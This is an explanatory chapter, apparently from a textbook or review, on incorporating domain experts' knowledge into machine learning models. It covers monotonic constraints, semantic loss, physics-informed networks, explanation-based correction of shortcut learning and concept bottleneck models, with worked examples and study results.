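In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) studied how to build doctors' monotonic rules into a model. The task was to predict whether each of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer would be alive ten years later. Both a neural network and a set of boosted trees sometimes predicted better survival for a worse cancer stage, with everything else held fixed.

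The researchers surveyed five clinicians, asking how an increase in each feature would affect a patient's chance of survival if nothing else changed. They kept the features on which a majority agreed and discussed them with their main clinical collaborator. This produced nine rules. Survival must not rise with age, other illnesses, four measures of cancer stage, the level of PSA (a blood protein that doctors use as a marker for prostate cancer), or two grades describing how abnormal the cancer cells look.

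The researchers imposed the rules on the boosted trees, for which standard software already supports monotonic constraints. With 68,345 training patients, the AUC was 0.77 with or without the rules. The unconstrained curves zigzagged even where there were plenty of patients, so a lack of data doesn't fully explain the mistakes. They then repeated the comparison with smaller training sets, drawing 300 of each size. The rules improved performance with 100 or 200 patients and made no visible difference with more.

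The nine restrictions probably did not reduce performance because many different models fit such data about equally well, and the restrictions select one that doctors can accept. To test whether any restrictions would have worked as well, the team reversed all nine, so that survival could not fall with age or stage. Performance was then significantly worse at every size of training set.

Doctors could not easily tell the two models apart from single cases. Six clinicians reviewed 216 patients, one clinician per patient, by comparing bar charts of the five features that mattered most to each model's prediction. They preferred the constrained model 47.7 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 41 to 54), about what guessing would give. They chose it more often when the two models' reasoning differed more. Vallon and colleagues take this as early evidence that doctors' preferences could one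 day be used to train such models, but the overall result makes that evidence weak.

The charts may have been the wrong thing to show, because a monotonic rule concerns how predictions change from one patient to another, and nobody can see that in a chart for one patient.

Such a rule would only partly repair the pneumonia model. Suppose a doctor had required that asthma not lower the predicted risk of death. Because asthma is associated with lower risk in the data, the best fit the rule allows in a simple additive model gives asthma no effect. The model would no longer treat asthma as protective, but its predictions would still leave out the real danger of asthma.

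### Logical rules and the semantic loss

Some knowledge concerns how several outputs fit together. A heart trace might show normal rhythm, fibrillation or flutter, and an expert could require exactly one of the three. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turn such rules into a penalty. They treat the network's outputs as independent probabilities, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that random draws from them would satisfy the rule:

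semantic loss = −log Σ (probability of each combination that satisfies the rule)

Suppose the outputs for the three rhythms are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2. The probability that exactly one is true is

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.544

and the loss is about 0.61. If the outputs become 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05, the loss falls to about 0.15. It would also be 0.15 if the network gave the 0.95 to the wrong rhythm, since the rule requires one answer without specifying which.

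This penalty needs no labels, so the network can also learn from unlabelled cases. With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones, the penalty raised accuracy from 78.5 to 98.4 per cent. With every image labelled, it made almost no difference (99.34 and 99.36 per cent). Most of the gain probably came from pushing the network towards confident answers, because an older penalty that does only this reached 96.3 per cent.

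Harder rules give a better test. In one task, a network had to mark the shortest path across a four-by-four grid with some connections missing. In another, it had to use a person's ranking of six kinds of sushi to predict how they would rank four others.

| Task and training | Obeys the rule | Entire answer correct | Single parts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid path, ordinary loss | 7.0% | 5.6% | 85.9% |
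| Grid path, with semantic loss | 69.9% | 28.5% | 83.1% |
| Sushi ranking, ordinary loss | 2.7% | 1.0% | 75.8% |
| Sushi ranking, with semantic loss | 55.3% | 13.6% | 72.4% |

The ordinary networks got most of the parts right but hardly ever produced a usable whole. The semantic loss helped a great deal, but about 30 per cent of the paths still broke the rule, and well over half of the valid paths were incorrect.

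An expert's wording doesn't affect this penalty, since logically equivalent statements always give the same loss. Wording can matter in methods based on fuzzy logic, which replace "and" and "or" with arithmetic. When Xu and colleagues tried one of these methods on the digits, the first wording gave a constant value and the second barely varied, so the network learned nothing from either. With the semantic loss, however, a complicated rule may have too many valid combinations to add up directly. The team compiles the rule into a circuit that shares the repeated calculations, but for some rules even this is hard.

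### Equations as penalties

Physicists can often state their knowledge as an equation. A physics-informed neural network takes a place x and a time t and predicts a quantity u, such as temperature. Its loss includes a penalty for violating the equation at a sample of points. For a pattern that drifts along at speed β without changing shape, the equation is

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

and the penalty is the average square of the left-hand side. Other terms in the loss cover the starting pattern and the edges of the region.

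Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, tested this on problems with known solutions. The first was a sine wave that moves along without changing shape. The network did well at low speeds, but once the speed, β, exceeded 10, its relative error reached almost 100 per cent, about the same as predicting zero everywhere. On a second equation, which combines spreading with growth, the error was 93 per cent in one setting and 50 per cent in an easier one.

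The network was large enough to represent the right answer. Krishnapriyan and colleagues attribute the failure to the penalty, which made the loss much harder to minimise. Lowering λ made training easier, but the network's answer then violated the equation. Two changes worked better: starting with a low speed and raising it during training, or having the network learn one short stretch of time before the next. These cut the error by up to one or two orders of magnitude.

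Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, attribute the failures to overfitting instead. They plotted the violations and found that the networks satisfied the equation at the sampled points but not between them. In the sine wave example, a network could match the wave at the start, drop to zero before the first sampled point, and incur almost no penalty, because zero everywhere also satisfies the equation. The dose rule has the same weakness, since its penalty covers only the doses in the data. Standard methods against overfitting eliminated the failures, and an extended version needed up to 23 times fewer sampled points.

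A low penalty is weak evidence that a model obeys the physics. *Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data* (2026) notes that the average penalty can be low while serious violations remain in small areas. *A derivative-fidelity failure mode in physics-informed neural networks* (2026) adds that a network can predict values well but their rates of change badly. For example, a ripple of 0.01 × sin(100x) changes a prediction by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by as much as 1. The paper also cites a comparison in which solutions with similarly small penalties had quite different patterns of flow and magnetic field. A physicist should inspect these patterns as well as the penalty.

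Practitioners can build some conditions in exactly. If the starting pattern is sin(x), the network N can enter the prediction as

u(x, t) = sin(x) + t × N(x, t)

which equals sin(x) at time zero whatever N does. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) recommends this kind of construction where possible when a model keeps violating its boundary conditions.

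### Conservation and symmetry

Conservation laws suit hard constraints because they are a form of bookkeeping. Suppose a weather model predicts 22, 31 and 52 units of water vapour in three regions for tomorrow. Today's vapour, plus evaporation and minus rain, comes to 100, and none crosses the outer border. The predictions add up to 105, so a final step can project them onto the permitted set by removing a third of the excess from each region:

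corrected value = prediction − (105 − 100) / 3

This gives about 20.3, 29.3 and 50.3. Multiplying each prediction by 100/105 would also restore the total, but give 21.0, 29.5 and 49.5. The law specifies the sum but not which region was wrong, so a meteorologist still has to decide how to divide the correction among the regions.

Such a correction matters more the longer the model runs. Suppose an uncorrected model gains 0.01 per cent of its water at every six-hour step. After ten days, or 40 steps, the excess is 0.4 per cent, which a forecaster might never notice. After ten years, or about 14,600 steps, the model has more than four times the water it started with. A purely learned model could therefore predict next week's weather well and still be useless for climate. It doesn't follow that a constrained model would forecast better. Krishnapriyan and colleagues caution that hard constraints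 can require a lot of computation and do not guarantee better results.

Symmetry is another kind of knowledge that a practitioner can build in. Adding rotated copies of skin photographs encourages a network to ignore orientation. Averaging its predictions over the four quarter turns of each photograph guarantees that a quarter turn changes nothing:

f′(x) = ¼ [f(x) + f(x turned 90°) + f(x turned 180°) + f(x turned 270°)]

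The guarantee does harm if the symmetry is false. Two drug molecules can be mirror images and act differently in the body, but a network with built-in mirror symmetry must give both the same score, however much data it is trained on. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* describes a similar problem in quantum chemistry. If the first guess at a solution is symmetric, training preserves the symmetry exactly, so chemists' software commonly includes tools for breaking it.

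### When the rule is wrong or won't go into a formula

A sensible-sounding rule can be false over part of its range. Suppose the real risk of death is 0.30 at a low dose of a drug, 0.20 at a medium dose and 0.40 at a high one. The low dose is riskier than the medium one because it leaves the disease untreated. A pharmacologist thinking of side effects might still say that risk rises with dose. With equal numbers of patients at each dose, the best fit that obeys this rule predicts risks of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.40. The model then rates the low and medium doses as equally safe, although the medium dose is safer.

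A soft constraint would let strong evidence override a mistaken rule, which is a good reason to use one for rules of thumb. Hard constraints seem better suited to definitions and bookkeeping, where an exception would mean an error in the data. With either kind, it is useful to compare the fit with and without the rule. A large loss of accuracy, like the one Vallon and colleagues saw when they reversed their rules, is a reason to question the rule.

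Much of what experts know never reaches this stage. Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Some Techniques for Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge*, say that people must give a machine their knowledge "in a suitably precise form". Their informal examples include that a peroxide bridge, a chemical group, is relevant to blocking a protein, and that the probability of a positive answer should be at least 0.9. A chemist might say the first, but turning it into something like the second means choosing a number the chemist never gave.

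Social and ethical concerns are harder still. Chen and colleagues describe a public official who wants a project's chance of funding to rise with the size of the population it serves. That is easy to write down, since it names an input and a direction, but they doubt that norms and ethics can always be stated so precisely. They also quote a penalty meant to promote demographic parity, under which every group receives positive predictions at the same rate:

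R = 1 − (average probability of a positive prediction in the protected group)

The formula as written reaches zero only when everyone in the protected group receives a positive prediction, and it doesn't include the other groups. A lawyer who had asked for equal treatment might well object to this, but would first need someone to explain the formula.

Finally, a rule about a network's outputs does little to constrain what the network bases them on. A network can satisfy the dose rule and still predict a higher risk whenever an X-ray carries a particular hospital's mark, because the mark adds the same amount to the predicted risk at every dose. Preventing this requires a constraint on what the network uses to reach its answer, such as a penalty on its explanations.

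## Correcting the model's reasons through its explanations

Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia partly from a hospital's mark in the corner of the X-ray. Most of its answers are right, so a radiologist who sees only the answers has little to correct. A heat map brightest over the mark would reveal the problem, and the radiologist could then reject the reason while accepting the answer.

Explanatory interactive learning uses that objection to train the network. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) describe the method as a loop in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*. A program picks a case, the network predicts its label, and an explanation method highlights the parts of the input that influenced the prediction. The expert checks the prediction and the explanation. If the label is wrong, the expert supplies the right one, as in active learning. If the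 label is right but the reason is wrong, the expert marks the highlighted parts that should not have influenced the prediction. The program converts the marks into a training signal, retrains the network and picks another case.

Several methods can do the highlighting. LIME hides parts of one input in many combinations and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. An input gradient measures, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where each unit produces a map of where it responds in the image. It weights these maps by their effect on the answer and adds them up, which gives a coarser heat map than an input gradient does.

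### Two ways to pass the correction back

The CAIPI algorithm, which Teso and Kersting presented in 2019, changes the data. For each part that the expert marks, it adds several copies of the image with that part altered and everything else, including the label, left alone. The new content can be random, a fixed alternative, or the same part of another training image with the same label. (The last choice would do little against a mark that appears on every pneumonia image.)

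A model with two inputs shows why these counterexamples work:

score = w₁ × (cloudiness of the lung) + w₂ × (brightness of the corner) + b

Suppose w₂ is 4, and an X-ray with pneumonia and a bright mark scores 3, a probability of 0.95. Its cross-entropy loss is only 0.05. The expert then adds a copy with the mark blacked out, which lowers the corner's brightness from 1 to 0. The copy scores −1, a probability of 0.27, and its loss is 1.31. Training can reduce this loss by shrinking w₂ and making the model rely more on the lung. This method is a form of data augmentation in which the explanation helps the expert decide what to alter, so it works with any kind of model.

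The alternative is to change the loss. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed

loss = Σ −y log ŷ + λ₁ Σ (A × ∂(Σ log ŷ)/∂x)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, where y is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and ŷ is the predicted probability. The middle term sums over every pixel x of every image. A is 1 where the expert has marked a pixel irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The derivative measures how much the log probabilities, added up over the classes, would change if that pixel changed slightly. Squaring it makes increases and decreases count alike. The last term keeps the parameters θ small, a standard way to reduce overfitting.

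For the X-ray that scored 3, the derivative with respect to the corner is w₂ × (1 − 2 × 0.95), or −3.6, and its square is about 13. If w₂ were 0.1 and the probability were the same, the square would be less than 0.01. A pixel that the expert has not marked adds nothing to the penalty, however strongly it affects the answer.

The penalty discourages wrong reasons without requiring any particular right one. Ross and his co-authors chose this design partly because even a relevant pixel can have a small gradient when the network is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large that gradient should be. The design also suits experts who can say that a hospital's mark is irrelevant but couldn't outline everything that matters in a lung.

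Practitioners normally choose a setting like λ₁ by accuracy on held-out data, but here the held-out images contain the same shortcut, so that accuracy is a poor guide. Ross and colleagues advise raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. Setting it ten times too high or too low made little difference, but a much larger value made the network's predictions no better than chance.

They also tested how many marks the method needs, using small artificial images that a network could classify by either of two rules. Switching the network from one rule to the other took marks on about 1,000 images, or 5 per cent of the data. Fifty marked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

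An expert who doesn't know what the wrong reason is can choose among trained models instead. The practitioner trains one network, automatically marks whatever it relied on most, trains another with those marks, and repeats. The expert then inspects the models and picks the one with the best reasons.

### From planted decoys to sugar beet leaves

Ross and colleagues tested their loss on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit, but in the test images it was random. The network's test accuracy was 55 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for the same network on ordinary digits. Marking the squares as irrelevant restored the lost accuracy.

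Schramowski and colleagues ran a similar test on small pictures of clothing. Accuracy was 48 per cent without correction, 82 per cent with one counterexample per training image, and 85 per cent with three or five. The right-reasons loss also reached 85 per cent. A program stood in for the human annotator and correctly marked every decoy on every training image, so the result shows what perfect corrections can achieve.

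Their main study addressed a real scientific problem, detecting a fungal disease called Cercospora leaf spot in sugar beet. They took 2,410 images of healthy and infected leaf discs with a hyperspectral camera, which records many narrow bands of light, including some that people can't see. A network distinguished the two classes with a balanced accuracy of 99 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each class, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The result was suspiciously good, since only about half of the infected samples had visible symptoms.

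The team made Grad-CAM heat maps and grouped similar ones. The network relied on the leaf tissue for healthy leaves, but for infected leaves it relied on the agar, the jelly under the disc, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The agar under infected leaves reflected light differently.

A plant biologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, so the team marked everything outside the leaf in every image. They then retrained the network with a version of the right-reasons loss that penalised sensitivity in the last convolutional layer instead of in the pixels. Afterwards, the heat maps highlighted the leaf and often the disease spots. The team had no test images without the agar cue, so they replaced the background in the test images with average values.

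| Test images | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |
| Ordinary colour, original background | 89% | 87% |

Correction lowered the score practitioners would normally report but raised the scores that matter more. In the hardest test, the uncorrected network did no better than guessing. The corrected network's accuracy also fell, from 95 to 82 per cent, so it may still have used the background a little, or the unnatural backgrounds may have disrupted it in some other way.

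The correction did not fully work on the colour images. The team tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000, but none consistently stopped the network from using the background across training runs. They suggest that much of the useful information about the leaf lies outside the visible range, so the colour images gave the network less to use in place of the background.

The biologist's feedback amounted to a single instruction to ignore the background, and a practitioner could probably have followed it by blanking out the background before training. The explanations were most useful for showing that the model needed correcting. The team chose λ₁ by looking at the heat maps, so the improved heat maps are weaker evidence of success than the tests with altered backgrounds.

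### Physicians who redraw the heat map

In a more recent test, real physicians supplied the corrections. *MEDebiaser* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that shows Grad-CAM heat maps on chest X-rays and lets a physician outline the regions that matter. The loss then penalises the difference between the heat map and the outline, with a weight that depends on how common the condition is in the data. Unlike the right-reasons loss, this loss also directs the network towards the relevant regions.

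Physicians chose 100 X-rays, focusing on pleural thickening, a rare label that the network often got wrong, and outlined regions on them. The researchers then trained the network further on these images, either with the outlines or with the labels alone. The outlines raised the AUC from 0.613 to 0.675 and precision from 0.140 to 0.160. The comparison is fair because both versions used the same images, but the resulting model was still poor, with 84 of every 100 positive answers wrong. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the gain does not show that the outlines removed a shortcut that would fail at another hospital.

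To save physicians' time, the tool can start with the images on which the network is unsure, those with diffuse heat maps, or those whose labels often occur together. Like other active learning, this can miss images on which a shortcut makes the network confident. Grouping the heat maps of a whole data set, as the sugar beet team did, seems more likely to show experts such images.

Other researchers have worked on better counterexamples. Adding a realistic disease to an X-ray of a healthy chest is harder than blacking out a corner. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a free tool that adds a chosen finding to an existing chest X-ray in response to a written prompt, and reports an evaluation of the edited images with radiologists. A practitioner can use such images to check whether adding one disease changes the network's prediction for another. The paper's results suggest that leading models trained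 to detect many conditions at once may rely on shortcuts.

### Does the behaviour change, or only the picture?

*Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends letting radiologists comment on explanations and adjusting training so that attention maps overlap as much as possible with regions people have outlined by hand. The main objection to this kind of training is that improving the map may not improve the model. Ross and colleagues themselves stated the assumption that constraining explanations should change a model's behaviour *if* the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully.

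An input gradient is accurate about very small changes, but a shortcut may involve a large one. Suppose the corner's brightness x is always 0 or 1 in the training images, and the corner contributes this amount to the score:

4 × (3x² − 2x³)

The derivative is 24x(1 − x), which is zero at both 0 and 1. The right-reasons penalty is therefore zero and the heat map shows nothing in the corner, yet removing the mark still lowers the score by 4. Physics penalties that hold only at the sampled points fail in a similar way. A counterexample with the mark removed would expose the problem, because it tests the whole change from x = 1 to x = 0.

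In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested the objection on two modern types of image network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that tended to go with the label, or a colour cast over the whole image. They then compared methods that constrain the explanation with methods that use the object's outline to alter the training images.

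Constraining the explanation improved the explanation more than the network's accuracy. The share of the explanation's weight that fell on the object rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images with random shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra copies of the images that showed only the object raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. In tests on images that contained only the object or only the shortcut, this training also shifted the networks' reliance from the shortcut to the object the most.

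How much the pictures improved also depended on how the researchers made them. They had trained the networks using gradient-based explanations, and the gains were clearest in other gradient-based explanations. Gains were weaker and less consistent with LIME and two other methods that don't use gradients, as one would expect if training had partly taught the networks to produce good gradients.

In one case, a combination of methods made a model rely less on a strong corner-square shortcut. Accuracy also rose, and the explanations shifted to the object. But the explanations became worse at identifying the pixels that affected the prediction when the researchers altered them. The explanations had apparently changed more than the model's behaviour, so an expert who relied on them would have thought the correction more complete than it was.

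These gains are much smaller than the 37 points in the clothing test by Schramowski and colleagues. Dembinsky and colleagues included weak shortcuts in their averages, which leave little to correct, and the clearest gains came with strong ones. But they chose each penalty's weight by its accuracy on images with random shortcuts. A practitioner with only biased data couldn't do this, so the gains may be smaller in practice. The images were also artificial, and the researchers call for tests on natural shortcuts, especially in medicine.

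Earlier results were also mixed. Dembinsky and colleagues cite work by Viviano and others in which such penalties could help when conditions changed but hurt when they didn't. In that work, better-placed heat maps also did not necessarily improve accuracy on new kinds of data. Dembinsky and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from Talies and others, who took the target explanation from the physical stress around the tip of a crack. A target explanation based on a known cause seems safer than an outline of whatever looks relevant to a person.

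No method dealt reliably with the colour cast, because it covers both the object and the background, so an expert has no region to mark. The same would be true of signs of race in X-rays, which are not confined to one part of the image.

For most of these problems, if the part an expert marked can be separated from the rest of the image, the practitioner should probably use the marks to alter images, both for training and for testing the result. Checking whether the model's answer stays the same, as it should, when the suspected cue changes gives better evidence than a second heat map.

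### Can people give and use this feedback?

Explanatory interactive learning also depends on accurate corrections. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately 713 online participants made corrections. Each participant saw heavily blurred photographs with a box marking where a fictitious model had supposedly found a face. They had six seconds per photograph to accept the box or move it.

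In the two experiments, the participants' boxes covered on average 76 and 78 per cent of the true face area. On difficult images, the figures were 62 and 66 per cent. Participants were also less accurate when the model's box started in the wrong place. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether seeing many good or bad explanations early on would bias later corrections, and found only small, inconsistent effects.

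Errors of this size could harm a model. If a radiologist's outline covers two thirds of a lesion and the loss penalises everything outside it, training will discourage the network from using the remaining third. Specialists with more time should do better than these participants, though the edge of a lesion can be harder to locate than a face. Because the study had no real model to train, Pesenti and colleagues could not measure how much harm the errors would have done.

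People may also fail to learn much from an explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (March 2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues reported an experiment with 200 online participants and a simulated AI. The AI sorted wavy lines into two classes according to whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. Other peaks and valleys of similar size made this stretch hard to find without help. A heat map highlighted it, but for some groups the researchers shifted the highlight so that it only partly overlapped the stretch. Participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 lines with feedback after each, then for 20 more without feedback.

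| Overlap of the heat map with the true cause | Correct predictions in the final test |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

During the 20 lines with feedback, only the group with fully correct heat maps rose clearly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The test results were less clear, and the difference between the 100 and 85 per cent groups was inconclusive. In the 70 and 55 per cent groups, nobody predicted more than three quarters of the test answers correctly. Even so, 37 per cent of the 55 per cent group said they understood how the AI worked, so an expert may feel confident even when an explanation is misleading.

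Correct heat maps were not enough for everyone either. Of the 51 people who had them, 23 predicted at least 80 per cent of the test answers, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. Baer and colleagues deliberately chose a task in which subject knowledge did not help, so a cardiologist reading a heart trace might do better. Some corrections also require much less understanding. The plant biologist, for example, could reject the agar without being able to predict any of the answers.

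Rudin's objection to heat maps applies here too. Even a perfect heat map showed only which stretch of the input was decisive, not whether a peak or a valley there led to a given answer. A radiologist might likewise approve a highlight over the right part of the lung when the network was responding to a texture with no medical meaning. Marking a region can't correct that mistake, because the network is already using the right region.

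## Models that predict through named concepts

Concept bottleneck models let a radiologist correct what a network detects in an X-ray, whereas a heat map only lets them object to the part of the image that the network uses. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design that splits a prediction into two steps. A concept network takes an X-ray of a knee and predicts ten findings that radiologists have names for, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A much smaller answer network receives only those ten values and predicts how severe the arthritis is. If the concept network misclassifies a smudge as a bone spur, the radiologist can overwrite that value, which researchers call an intervention, and the answer network recalculates the severity.

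Concept bottleneck models give experts back some of the control they had when they designed the features. Nobody knows how to write a good program for measuring bone spurs, but experts only have to choose the concepts and label examples, and the network learns to detect them. Rudin's case for readable models was weakest for images, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. In a concept bottleneck model, the network that predicts the answer takes the concepts as inputs, which a doctor can understand.

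A practitioner can build such a model from an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss for each concept. Labeling takes the most work, since every training image needs a value for every concept.

### Overwriting one concept

Suppose a model for atrial fibrillation uses three concepts, each either 0 or 1:

score = 2 × (P waves missing) + 1.5 × (gaps irregular) − 1 × (frequent extra beats) − 1.5

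Extra beats count against fibrillation because they can also cause irregular gaps. For one trace, the concept network gives the values 0, 1 and 1, which produce a score of −1 and a probability of 0.27. A cardiologist sees that the supposed P waves in the trace are only noise. Changing the first value to 1 raises the score to 1 and the probability to 0.73.

The cardiologist could make the same edit just to find out how much the model's answer depends on the P waves. But Koh and colleagues point out that an edit changes a number in the model and doesn't show what would happen to the patient. Swelling might help a model predict arthritis without causing it, in which case reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

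The researchers tested interventions on knee X-rays held out of training. A program stood in for the radiologist by looking up the recorded value of each concept. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. Most of the recorded values came from a single radiologist, so the researchers thought that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but they said only careful studies with people could show this.

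They also trained models to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Corrections helped here too, though it took several to make a large difference. These results are optimistic, because the simulated corrections were never wrong and the data gave every bird of a species the same attributes.

### Three ways to train the two networks

In independent training, the practitioner trains the concept network on the concept labels and the answer network on the true concept values. In sequential training, the answer network learns from the concept network's predictions instead, so it can rely less on concepts that the concept network detects badly. Joint training adjusts both networks at once to minimise

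loss = error in the answer + λ × (total error in the concepts)

If λ is small, training can distort the concepts in whatever way improves the answer. The table shows the errors without any corrections.

| Training | Typical error in knee severity | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network without concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |

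On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. This task is close to a best case because radiologists use the same findings to assign the severity grade. On the bird task, the bottleneck reduced accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points.

Correcting the concepts changed how the models ranked. When the program corrected all ten knee concepts, independent training gave the lowest error, probably because its answer network had learned from true values. Correcting the concepts slightly increased the error of a joint model with a λ of only 0.01. A practitioner who compares models only on their accuracy before correction could therefore choose one that an expert's corrections don't improve.

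A bottleneck may also make a model rely less on a shortcut. Koh and colleagues pasted photos of each bird species onto its own type of background for training, and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63 per cent of the birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified 48 to 50 per cent. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so a background predicts the concept less well than it predicts the species. A bottleneck would not help if the shortcut were correlated with a concept, for example if most X-rays with bone spurs came from one hospital.

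Experts can also influence how the model computes its answer from the concepts. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026), the user lists the mathematical operations that may combine the concepts, and a program searches for formulas that use only those operations. The "experts" in the title are these formulas. A physicist who considers an exponential relationship implausible can leave exponentials off the list, and can change the list later without retraining the concept network.

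### When a concept carries more than its name

Most concept networks pass on graded values such as 0.7 instead of 0 or 1, and the exact value can carry information that has nothing to do with the concept. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose joint training gives "frequent extra beats" a weight of −10, and everything else in a trace adds 8 to the score. A value of 0.7 then gives a score of 1 and a probability of 0.73, while a value of 0.9 gives a score of −1 and a probability of 0.27. Both values mean the trace probably has extra beats, but the difference between them might reflect mains hum. If a cardiologist agrees that there are extra beats and enters a 1, the score falls to −2 and the probability to 0.12, even though the cardiologist only confirmed what the network had already predicted about the concept.

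*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that joint and sequential training tend to put extra information into the concepts, and that independent training comes closest to the intended behaviour. It also names two published measures of such leakage, the Oracle and Niche Impurity Scores. The Oracle score takes into account that true concepts already predict each other to some extent. For example, missing P waves and irregular gaps often occur together. If the model's value for one concept predicts another concept better than the true value does, it must contain extra information.

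Another check is to hide the evidence for a concept. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, covered the parts of a hummingbird image that certain concepts describe. The scores for several of those concepts rose when they should have fallen, but the model still named the species correctly. This is a single example, but it shows that accurate concept predictions on ordinary images are not enough, because the network may be predicting the concept from the wrong part of the image.

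One remedy is to let only 0 or 1 through to the answer network, which would remove the difference between 0.7 and 0.9. Some leakage can remain, because a pattern of zeros and ones across many concepts can also carry extra information. Galliamov and colleagues instead add a penalty on how much information the concept values hold about the input. They report less leakage and more effective corrections. Accuracy rose for every model they tried on the birds, but fell slightly for some on a set of animal photographs. The best bottleneck model with their penalty identified 78 per cent of the birds, while a network without concepts identified 92 per cent. That gap is much larger than the one Koh and colleagues had found.

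### Robots with a known rule

When a model makes errors on real data, it is hard to tell whether the model or the labels are at fault. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) looked at 123 papers on concept-based models and found that 72 used the same bird photographs, in which some concept labels are wrong or missing. They built a benchmark of cartoon robots, which a model must sort into two types, Glorps and Drents, by physical traits such as foot shape. They wrote the sorting rule, so they know the true value of every concept and which concepts determine a robot's type.

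They tested the standard model and three variants. CEM represents each concept by several numbers, ProbCBM represents the uncertainty about each concept, and ECBM trains concept detection and the final prediction together. The corrections came either from the true values or from an "expert", a program that gave the right value for each concept 80 per cent of the time. In the table, each model uses the seven concepts in the true rule.

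| Model | No correction | Up to one, always right | Up to one, by the "expert" | All, always right | All, by the "expert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 91.8% | 88.6% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| CEM | 84.2% | 87.8% | 85.4% | 89.2% | 84.6% |
| ProbCBM | 86.8% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 90.2% | 84.3% |
| ECBM | 87.3% | 85.0% | 84.4% | 91.0% | 85.4% |

An ordinary network without concepts was right about 88 per cent of the time. One perfect correction raised the standard model's accuracy well above that, but one correction by the simulated expert only raised it to the same level. Further corrections by this expert reduced accuracy, presumably because they replaced many values that the model had already got right. An expert who is sometimes wrong should probably correct only the concepts the model is unsure about.

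ECBM's predictions got worse after one concept was corrected, even when the correction was perfect. Before any correction, ECBM predicts the type of robot from its encoding of the whole image. A correction may make it depend more on the concepts, so that it loses more information from the image than the one true value adds.

The team also had a language model make the corrections. It was right about as often as the simulated expert, but its corrections gave the standard model only 11 per cent of the benefit of perfect corrections, compared with 42 per cent for the simulated expert's. The language model made most of its mistakes on whether a robot had knees, which was also the concept that the network could only guess at. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers for that concept alone, the gains swapped too. The simulated expert was equally reliable on every concept, but real specialists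 probably make more mistakes on some than on others. If doctors struggle with the same findings as the network does, their corrections will help less than the table indicates.

A plausible constraint can also make corrections less useful. The researchers required that having knees never count against classifying a robot as one of the two types. In the true rule, knees did count against that type, so training set the weight to zero. Accuracy before corrections went up because the model no longer used a concept it could not predict reliably. But correcting every concept then added only 1 or 2 points, compared with about 8 without the constraint. A practitioner who checked only the accuracy before corrections would have kept the constraint.

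In a second task, the model checks completed Sudoku grids and refers the doubtful ones to a person. A valid grid must satisfy 27 conditions, one for each row, column and block, and each condition is a concept. The person can check a few of these instead of the whole grid. When required to be 99 per cent accurate on the grids it decided, the standard model could decide 80 per cent of all grids without help, and an ordinary network only 3 per cent. With blurrier images, the standard model could decide only 59 per cent, because small errors add up over 27 concepts. If each concept is wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 24 per cent of grids contain at least one error, and this rises to 56 per cent if each concept is wrong 3 per cent of the time. When a person checked up to three concepts on each doubtful grid, the model could decide 71 per cent of the blurry grids.

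### Should a model use information that nobody named?

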